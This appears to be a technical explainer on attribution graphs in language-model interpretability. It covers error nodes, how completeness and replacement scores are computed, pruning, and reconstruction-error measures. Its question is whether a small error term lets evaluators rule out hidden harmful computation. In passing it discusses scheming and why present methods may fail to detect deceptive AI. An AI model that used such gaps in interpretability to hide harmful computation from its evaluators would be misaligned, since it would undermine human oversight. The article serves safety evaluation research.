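# Whether a small error term in an attribution graph limits what harmful computation could be hidden

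## Attribution graphs, error nodes and the claim that nothing harmful is hidden

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the computation, many of which people can name, and its arrows are numbered to show how much each piece contributed to the next. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

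An attribution graph never describes a model's computation completely. Error nodes represent whatever the description misses, and researchers compute scores for how much of the output depends on them. If that dependence is low and nothing in the graph looks harmful, an evaluator might infer that the graph accounts for nearly everything the model did, leaving little room for a hidden harmful computation. Whether this inference holds depends on what the error nodes contain and what kind of claim the evaluator wants to make.

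### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at each token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

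Attention layers move information between token positions. For each position, an attention layer computes how much to draw from each earlier position (the attention pattern) and then brings over a linearly transformed copy of the information there. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons with a nonlinear response. Normalisation steps rescale the vector.

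A typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes individual neurons poor units to study. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

### From transcoder to attribution graph

The method gets around the neurons by training a second network to imitate the MLP layers. This network, a transcoder, takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output by way of a very large set of units, its features, of which only a few are active at any moment. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the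 MLP there. The feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty keeps the description short enough to read but makes it less accurate, so some error is expected by design. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers label a feature mainly by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

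The cross-layer design also shortens paths in the graph. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. But as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the cross-layer graph omits an interaction that the per-layer graph shows, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer.

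Replacing $y^{\ell}$ with the trained transcoder's output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer gives the replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best version matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of test cases, drawn from tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match is poor partly because errors at one layer carry into the next layer's input and compound.

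To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. Then, at each layer and token position, they compute what the transcoder missed,

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

and add it back as a constant. The output of the local replacement model now matches that of the original exactly, and it is worth following why. Both models start from the same token vectors and the same attention patterns, so the transcoder receives the true input at the first MLP layer. It produces $\hat{y}^{1}$, the constant contributes $e^{1}$, and the sum is $y^{1}$ by definition. The next layer therefore receives its true input as well, and so on up to the logits.

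This argument holds even if the transcoder is poor. If its features never became active, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ would be zero, $e^{\ell}$ would equal $y^{\ell}$, and the match would still be exact, because the error terms would supply the entire output of the MLP layers. The match is therefore not evidence that anyone has explained the model.

The local model also matches the original only on the prompt in question, because the error terms are specific to that input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to the open Qwen-3 models, states this explicitly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. Even on the same prompt, the two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which they also respond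 alike when a researcher perturbs them.

The last step is to draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature, and the direct effect of one node on another becomes a single number. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and a target $t$, the edge is

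$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream alone or through the frozen attention layers. The value that reaches a feature's threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 from one earlier feature, −0.5 from another and 1.0 from an error node. Its input is 2.5, and a researcher can account for each part of that sum. Freezing has a cost, since the graph records what attention moved and leaves out why it moved it; Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability tools, has since announced a version of circuit tracing that covers attention.

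Two further choices limit what a reader of the graph sees. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. An output that the model was unlikely to give on that prompt therefore has no node. Researchers also prune the graph, which can have millions of edges. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

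### Error nodes

In the original model, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses depends on the layer's input, and so on earlier layers and the prompt. In the local replacement model, it is a constant copied from a recording. Changing an earlier feature does not change this constant, so no edges lead into the error node that represents it. Ameisen and colleagues write that such nodes "pop out of nowhere". Edges do lead out of them, because the constant is added to the residual stream. The graph therefore shows what an error node affects and how strongly, but not what caused the error.

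An error node has no label. It is a single vector containing everything the features missed at that layer and position, and it may reflect one mechanism or many. A researcher could use the original MLP to find which inputs produced the vector, but that means analyzing the neurons that the transcoder was meant to replace. Lindsey and colleagues include error nodes because the nodes at least give a sense of how incomplete the explanation is.

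Attribution graphs sometimes fail to explain behaviour that a safety evaluator would want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a request, scrambled with odd capitals and spellings, for password-stealing malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. Hanna and colleagues warn more generally that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report from five organisations that replicated or extended the method, found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the circuit.

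### Presence claims and absence claims

"Harmful computation" here means internal steps that lead to an output the evaluator wants to rule out, such as a security hole planted in code. Because the definition depends on the output, a feature labeled "malware" that leads to a refusal is not harmful in this sense.

Most published results from attribution graphs are presence claims, meaning claims that a model uses a particular mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote "Austin". To check this path, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones,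 it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for an intermediate Texas step, whatever the graph's error nodes contain. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this does little to weaken the evidence from the successful cases.

An absence claim is a claim that a model contains or uses no mechanism of a given kind, so it covers everything the researcher has not looked at. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a shortcut ran directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path through Texas. A researcher who validated the two-step path and stopped there would have been right that the model reasons through Texas, but wrong to add that it uses no shortcut.

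A failed search is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They leave open whether the model does not always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has the same ambiguity in a task about small numbers. Features for the number 1 turned up more often than features for higher numbers, perhaps because the model represents low numbers specially or because the transcoders missed the rest. That paper connects planning to scheming, meaning the pursuit of secret goals, and reports little complex planning in Qwen-3. Concluding that Qwen-3 does little complex planning would require a further argument, since the search could have missed some.

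Evaluators still want to claim that harmful computation is absent, because safety decisions often rest on such claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people who cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict its harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, doubts that present methods will solve this problem, and lists the difficulty of proving that deception is absent as one of their basic limits. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grades claims about features on six levels. Claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour. Claims of absence are hard to place on this scale because there is no feature to intervene on.

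### The inference and its premises

A small error term seems to limit how much harmful computation could be hidden from an evaluator. On a given prompt, each MLP output is by construction the sum of the part the features reconstruct and an error, $y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$. An evaluator who has read the features and found nothing harmful has only the errors left to worry about. Error influence is the share of total influence on the output that starts at error nodes. If it is a few per cent, any harmful computation the evaluator missed would seem to matter by only a few per cent.

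The conclusion needs four premises, and it needs all of them together.

1. The score measures how much is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues propose two scores, a completeness score and a replacement score, which weight the error nodes differently, and they use them to compare transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does badly. The two can disagree. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and then traced the edited model with the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06. The paper interprets the gap as error nodes absorbing what the transcoder could no longer model.

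2. A small unexplained amount has a small effect on behaviour. The scores divide up influence within a graph, whereas the evaluator cares about which output the model gives. To get from one to the other takes some account of what the output would have been had the error terms been different.

3. This holds on the inputs that matter. Each graph covers one prompt; the joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues likens the graphs to execution traces, records of a single run as opposed to descriptions of a general algorithm. The scrambled malware request was an unusual prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues expect a transcoder to do poorly on text unlike its training data. Someone trying to draw out harmful behaviour may well write prompts of that sort.

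4. The evaluator has read the explained part correctly. A harmful step can sit among the features under an innocent label, where it adds nothing to the error term. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against every two-digit sum, and found that they had mislabelled several when working from example texts alone. They had taken a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for a feature that responds to any sum ending in 5. They expect labelling to be harder still for the many gradations of refusal features, where no such complete check exists.

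## Computing completeness and replacement scores

An edge in an attribution graph represents only a direct effect. An error node in an early layer may have a negligible direct effect on the output and still affect it strongly through features in the layers between. To find how much of an output depends on error nodes, researchers therefore add up the effects along every path through the graph. Ameisen and colleagues do this with matrix algebra and compute both the completeness and replacement scores from the result.

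### From edges to influence

The calculation begins by turning edge weights into shares. Some weights are negative, because one node can push another's activation down, so Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values. They then divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same node, which makes every node's inputs sum to 1. If $A_{s \to t}$ is the raw edge from source $s$ to target $t$, as before, the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$ is

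$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r \to t}|}$$

These shares form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.

In the example above, a feature receives 2.0 from one earlier feature, −0.5 from another and 1.0 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 3.5, so the error node's share is 1.0/3.5, or about 0.29. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a simpler option, setting negative edges to zero, which makes the share 1.0/3.0, or 0.33. As a fraction of the feature's actual input of 2.5, the error node's contribution is 0.40. The three figures are fairly close here, but they can differ much more when large positive and negative edges nearly cancel.

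The matrix $A$ covers paths that are one edge long. Multiplying it by itself gives the paths of two edges: to get the entry for a source and a target, one multiplies the two shares along each route between them and adds up the routes. A third multiplication gives paths of three edges, and so on. Adding all of these produces the influence matrix,

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

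where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop. The compact form on the right follows because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. Each entry $B_{ts}$ is the combined strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$.

A graph usually traces several candidate next tokens, each with its own output node. To get one number per node, Ameisen and colleagues average its influence on the candidates, weighting each by its probability:

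$$v_s = \sum_{k} p_k\,B_{ks}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of candidate $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the candidates in the graph sum to 1. The formula gives output nodes zero influence because they have no outgoing edges. When Ameisen and colleagues prune edges, they set the influence of each output node to its probability instead, and the calculations below use the same convention.

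The published pseudocode for this calculation is missing a transpose. It stores targets in rows, as above, but then multiplies $B$ by a column of output probabilities. This computes the influence of the outputs on every other node, which is zero. Transposing $B$ first corrects the error.

### The two scores

It helps to run the calculation backward. Place one unit of influence on the output and divide it among the nodes that feed the output, in proportion to their shares. Divide each portion again among the nodes that feed that node, and continue. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a portion that reaches one of them stays there, and eventually the whole unit has settled on tokens and error nodes. The replacement score is the part that settled on tokens and the error influence is the part that settled on error nodes:

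$$R = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} v_s, \qquad E = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} v_s, \qquad R + E = 1$$

An error influence of 0.35 means that the researcher cannot trace 35% of the influence back to the prompt, even though the missed part also depends on the prompt in the original model.

The completeness score $C$ starts from individual nodes. For each node that has inputs, take the share that comes from tokens and features, as opposed to error nodes, and then average these shares, giving each node a weight equal to its influence on the output:

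$$C = \frac{\sum_t v_t \left(1 - \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} A_{ts}\right)}{\sum_t v_t}$$

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit" than the replacement score. A feature that gets most of its input from other features raises the completeness score, even when that input traces back to an error node. It raises the replacement score only to the extent that its input traces back to the tokens.

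### A chain worked by hand

Suppose a graph has one token, two features and one output, connected in a line. Feature $f$ takes 0.9 of its input from the token and 0.1 from an error node. Feature $g$ takes 0.8 from $f$ and 0.2 from another error node. The output takes 0.9 from $g$ and 0.1 from a third error node.

Working backward, $g$ has an influence of 0.9 on the output. The influence of $f$ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and that of the token is 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648, which is the replacement score. The error nodes account for the rest:

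- the one feeding the output has an influence of 0.1
- the one feeding $g$ has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- the one feeding $f$ has 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072

These sum to 0.352, and 0.648 + 0.352 = 1. The error node feeding $f$ and the one feeding the output each supply a tenth of their target's input, but the one feeding $f$ has less influence on the output because its effect shrinks at each later step.

For the completeness score, each node with inputs contributes as follows.

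| Node | Weight (influence on output) | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| $g$ | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| $f$ | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Total | 2.62 | | 2.268 |

Completeness is 2.268/2.62, or about 0.87. So an evaluator could truthfully report either that features and tokens account for 87% of the inputs in this graph or that more than a third of the influence on its output starts at error nodes.

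The completeness score of 0.87, unlike the replacement score, also depends on which nodes enter the average. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a program that computes one minus the error share will treat them as fully explained. Including them raises the score to 3.268/3.62, or about 0.90. Leaving out the output node and averaging over $f$ and $g$ alone lowers it to 0.84. Before comparing completeness scores from two programs, an evaluator needs to know which nodes each one includes.

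### Why depth lowers the replacement score

In the chain, the replacement score is the product of the non-error shares, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, so each further step lowers it. The completeness score is an average, so a further step of similar quality barely changes it. If a tenth of every node's input comes from errors, completeness is 0.90 for a chain of any length, while replacement is 0.73 after three steps, 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten. Keeping replacement above 0.90 over ten steps would require an error share of about 1% or less at each step.

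The two scores have an exact relationship when completeness averages over all nodes with inputs, including the output. Let $L$ be the average number of edges between the output and the token or error node where the backward tracing stops, with each path weighted by its strength. Then

$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{L}$$

This is because each portion of influence can reach an error node only once, at the end of its path. The completeness score spreads that one arrival over all the steps in the path, of which there are $L$ on average. In the chain, $L$ is 2.62 (the total of the weights in the table), so one minus the completeness score is 0.352/2.62 = 0.134.

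This may also explain why, in *Circuit-Diff*, editing a fact lowered the replacement score much more than the completeness score. In a graph with long paths, a slightly larger error share at each step is enough to produce such a gap, even if the transcoder doesn't fail badly at any single step.

### Published values

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example graph from their 18-layer model. The prompt is about patent examiners, and the next token is "telephone". They built the graph once with a cross-layer transcoder and once with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features.

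| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so a typical node is explained about equally well in both graphs. The large difference in replacement scores must come mostly from path length. If the relationship above holds for these figures, the average path is about 1.9 edges long in the cross-layer graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues measured path length directly on another prompt, the analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, counting only paths that start at tokens. They found averages of 2.3 in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

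This makes a higher replacement score harder to interpret. When the original model does carry out the repeated steps that a cross-layer transcoder merges, the shorter path describes the model less accurately. Some of the gain from 0.37 to 0.61 may therefore come from how the cross-layer graph is drawn. An evaluator can safely use the replacement score to compare prompts under one transcoder, but comparisons between transcoders of different designs need more care.

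The table describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also chart average scores for unpruned graphs over 260 short passages from a general collection of training text. They report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. They write that they do not treat the metrics as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". Because the passages are ordinary text, the averages describe how well the method does on everyday prediction. An evaluator worried about malicious code would need scores from prompts about code.

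Even the better graph in the table has a replacement score of only 0.61, which means an error influence of 0.39, far above the few per cent that would make an absence claim attractive. Someone who read every feature in that graph and found them all harmless still could not explain where 39% of the influence came from.

### Pruning

An unpruned graph is too large to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a short factual prompt routinely activates 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph by hand. People nearly always read a pruned graph instead, and pruning changes the scores.

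Ameisen and colleagues rank all nodes by their influence $v_s$ and keep the most influential ones until they cover about 80% of the total. They then recompute influence on the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these cover about 98% of the remaining influence. They chose both thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

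When a graph is pruned, the removed nodes count as errors in its scores. Suppose a researcher prunes $f$ from the chain. The 0.8 that $g$ received from $f$ now counts as error, so all of $g$'s input is unexplained. Completeness falls from 0.87 to 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. Replacement falls to zero, because the only path from the token to the output ran through $f$. Real graphs have many parallel paths, so their scores fall less, but the drop is still noticeable. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds.

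| Node influence kept | Nodes remaining | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of the reading and lowers completeness by 0.17. This is a good trade for finding the main mechanism, but a worse one for an absence claim. The transcoder had identified the removed features, so they were not errors in the original sense, and a researcher could have looked each one up, but nobody did. With the default setting, about 30% of the weighted inputs in the acronym graph come from nodes that are either unexplained or unread, and a harmful step could be in either group. An absence claim should therefore be reported with the score of the pruned graph the evaluator read, which is lower than that of the full graph.

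Published diagrams usually simplify the graph further than pruning does. Researchers select a few dozen features, group them into labeled boxes and draw arrows between the boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because they often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that the prompt is a math problem. Such a diagram can support a claim that a computation is present, but it has no completeness score, and the larger graph's score does not apply to it.

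On long prompts, some features may be left out at an earlier stage, when the graph is traced. The number of active features grows with prompt length, so the circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues lets users limit how many nodes it traces back from, with a documented default maximum of 7,500 features. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token in their models. At that rate, the limit would cover every feature on a prompt of about 75 tokens, but not on a longer one. For their own long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues trace the most influential nodes first and treat the unexplored ones as errors when estimating influence. An evaluator who compares a long prompt with a short one should check that the software also treats untraced features as errors, since otherwise the scores measure different things.

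### Counting only the features that have labels

Birardi and Paulo apply the same reasoning to labels. Their method tests each feature on a few extra prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and groups features by the words they activate on. The scores then count only grouped features as explained and treat the rest like error nodes, even though the transcoder found them.

In a test on Gemma-2-2B with the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pruned graph had 1,182 features. The method placed 458 of them in eight groups with names such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". In a version of the same graph on Neuronpedia, a person selected 21 features and sorted them into five groups.

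| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features grouped | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By a person | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Birardi and Paulo compared the two groupings by intervention. For each of the 49 other states, they took a prompt about a city in that state, suppressed the state's features, amplified the features for Texas, Dallas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did so for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the groups chosen by a person. (Only the amplified groups differed, because no one had annotated the graphs for the other states.) Random features never produced "Austin". When they picked features by influence, ignoring labels, the model answered "Austin" for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features.

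A set of 21 features with a replacement score of 0.30 controlled the answer almost as well as a much larger set with a score of 0.53. The presence claim again holds, even though 70% of the influence ran through something other than the 21 features. The swap's success doesn't show what that other part of the graph was doing.

Counting only labeled features makes the score more useful for supporting an absence claim, because uninterpreted features then lower it. But the labels in the automatic version are coarse. With 458 features in eight groups, the average group has 57, and the score treats all of them as explained once the group has a name. A feature that responds to "Texas" counts as fully explained even if it also does something else.

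In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) change the unit of analysis from the token to the conversation turn. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which, unlike transcoders, reconstruct the same activations they take as input. They train the SAEs on the average activation over each turn, so a graph has a set of nodes for each turn at each layer and stays readable for long exchanges. They also report completeness and replacement scores for these graphs, but a high score here would show that the features explain the averaged signal well. Averaging discards whatever is specific to single tokens, and Der and colleagues found that features trained on averages reconstruct individual tokens very poorly. A harmful step on one or two tokens of a long reply might therefore hardly register in the average.

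### What the scores are shares of

Both scores measure shares of influence, a quantity defined inside the local replacement model. Influence is unsigned, so a node that pushed against the output counts the same as one that pushed for it. It is also linearised. The calculation freezes attention and normalisation and passes influence through each feature in proportion to its inputs, ignoring the threshold below which the feature would switch off. An error influence of 0.352 therefore does not mean that removing the error nodes would reduce the output's strength or probability by 35.2%. In experiments, influence does tend to agree with the effects of ablating individual features, but the definition does not guarantee this.

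Each score also applies only to one prompt and the outputs traced on it, and because those outputs are weighted by probability, the score can hide an unlikely output even when it has a node in the graph. Suppose a model gives a harmless token a probability of 98% and a harmful one 2%. If the replacement score is 0.98 for the harmless token and zero for the harmful one, the score for the whole graph is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0, or about 0.96. Error influence would be about 4%, although all of the influence behind the harmful token starts at error nodes. An evaluator who already knows which output to worry about can avoid this with the library from Hanna and colleagues, which can trace back from any chosen token or from the difference between two tokens. Tracing from the harmful token alone would give an error influence of 100%.

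## Measuring reconstruction error and reading the percentage

Completeness and replacement scores describe one prompt at a time. Researchers who publish a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder usually also report its reconstruction error, a percentage for how far its output falls from the real activations across a large sample of text. Ameisen and colleagues report about 11.5% for the largest transcoder of their 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These percentages usually compare squared distances, and two researchers can get very different values from the same errors, depending on what they divide by and how they average. The second figure therefore doesn't show that about a fifth of what Haiku's MLP layers compute remains unexplained.

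### Definitions

The common measures all start from the squared length of the error, $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$, averaged over many tokens. Normalised squared error (nMSE) divides this by the average squared length of the activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides it by the average squared distance between the activation and its mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

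Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Explained variance is one minus the FVU, so 5% unexplained means 95% explained.

A dictionary (the set of features in a transcoder or autoencoder) that always output zero would have a normalised squared error of 100%. Real dictionaries can do worse than this. Der and colleagues got an error of 180% when they used features trained on turn averages to reconstruct single tokens.

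Normalised squared error is lower than FVU for the same reconstruction when the activations have a large mean. FVU divides the squared error by the variance, while normalised squared error divides it by the average squared length, which equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean. If the mean supplies half of that total, an FVU of 20% becomes a normalised squared error of 10%. A dictionary that always output the mean would have a normalised squared error of 50%.

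Both measures also give more weight to tokens with long activations. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation ten times as long as the others. Its squared length is 100 times theirs, so it makes up just over half of the denominator in the normalised squared error. If a dictionary reconstructed this token perfectly and had an error of 20% on each of the other 99, the overall error would be about 10%.

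The percentage also depends on how many features the dictionary may use at once. The two transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, raising this number from 64 to 128 lowered the error by about 24%, while doubling the dictionary's size lowered it by 12%. A developer can therefore reduce the error by letting more features be active, but the evaluator then has more features to read on every prompt.

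### Converting squared error to length

To find how long the error vector is compared with the activation, take the square root of the normalised squared error.

| Squared error | Length of error vector relative to activation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 11.5% | 34% |
| 21.7% | 47% |

The length of the error vector is more useful than the squared error for someone reading an attribution graph, because edges are linear. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction doubles every edge out of its error node but quadruples the squared error. Reducing the squared error from 4% to 1% therefore only halves the error's direct effects.

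The lengths of 34% and 47% for the two transcoders are correct only if Ameisen and colleagues reported squared errors. They call their figures "normalized" reconstruction error and give no formula beside them. They probably mean squared error, since they train on it, compare training methods by it and use normalised mean squared error elsewhere in the paper. If their figures are already ratios of lengths, the squared errors are only 1.3% and 4.7%, so it is worth confirming the formula before relying on the figures.

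On the likely reading, the errors are substantial. A reconstruction whose error is 47% as long as the true vector can point up to 28 degrees away from it, and one with a 34% error can point up to about 20 degrees away. The percentages are averages over the sample's layers and tokens, so the error in a single layer can be much larger.

### Measuring the effect on predictions

Another approach is to replace the real activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and see how much its predictions change.

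Added loss is the simplest such measure. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, measured in nats, and researchers average this over a text. Added loss is the increase in that average when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For a dictionary trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan measured an added loss of 0.115 nats, which means the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token fell by about 11%.

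Added loss can miss large changes because it depends only on the token that came next in the text. If the reconstruction moves probability from one wrong token to another, the loss stays the same. Improvements on some tokens also cancel out damage on others.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids both problems by comparing the full set of predictions. If the original model gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the model with the reconstruction gives it $q_k$, the divergence is

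$$D_{KL} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It weights each term by the original model's probability, so unlikely outputs count for little. Suppose the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.1%, and the dictionary's reconstruction leaves out the mechanism an evaluator is looking for, so the probability falls to 0.001%. The divergence is only about 0.004 nats, even though the token's probability fell by 99%.

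"Loss recovered" rescales added loss to a percentage. Let $L_{orig}$ be the original loss, $L_{rec}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{abl}$ the loss after ablation, when a researcher sets the activation to zero or to its mean:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{abl} - L_{rec}}{L_{abl} - L_{orig}}$$

The percentage of loss recovered is often close to 100% because ablating a whole layer's activations can ruin the predictions. If the original loss is 2.5 and ablation raises it to 12.5, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.6 recovers 99%. A reconstruction with a loss of 3.0 increases the loss five times as much and still recovers 95%.

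All these measures depend on how many layers the researcher replaces at once. Delisle and Tan replaced one layer, while Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in the test described earlier and got a 50% match. The measures also require leaving out the error terms, because adding them back makes the match exact.

A dictionary with lower reconstruction error can still add more loss. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.037% of the variance unexplained and added 0.115 nats of loss. Their dictionary for Gemma-2-9B left 6.7% unexplained, about 180 times as much, but added 0.080 nats.

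### When one direction dominates the variance

Delisle and Tan trace Qwen's very low percentage to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write these values, and the positions that hold them serve as attention sinks, which attract attention more or less regardless of the text. Because the values are so large, most of the variance in the middle layers can lie along a single direction. A dictionary learns to reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which makes the total error small even when the dictionary reconstructs everything else much worse.

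The correction is simple. Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The error splits into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, so

$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w\,\text{FVU}_{dominant} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{rest}$$

If the error along the dominant direction is close to zero, the first term drops out and

$$\text{FVU}_{rest} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{total}}{1 - w}$$

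When $w$ is 0.9, a total error of 5% means an error of 50% on the rest. In the dictionaries Delisle and Tan trained, the dominant direction accounted for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error, and the approximation matched the measured ratio to within 0.2%.

| Model | Dominant direction's share of variance | Total error | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% |
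| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

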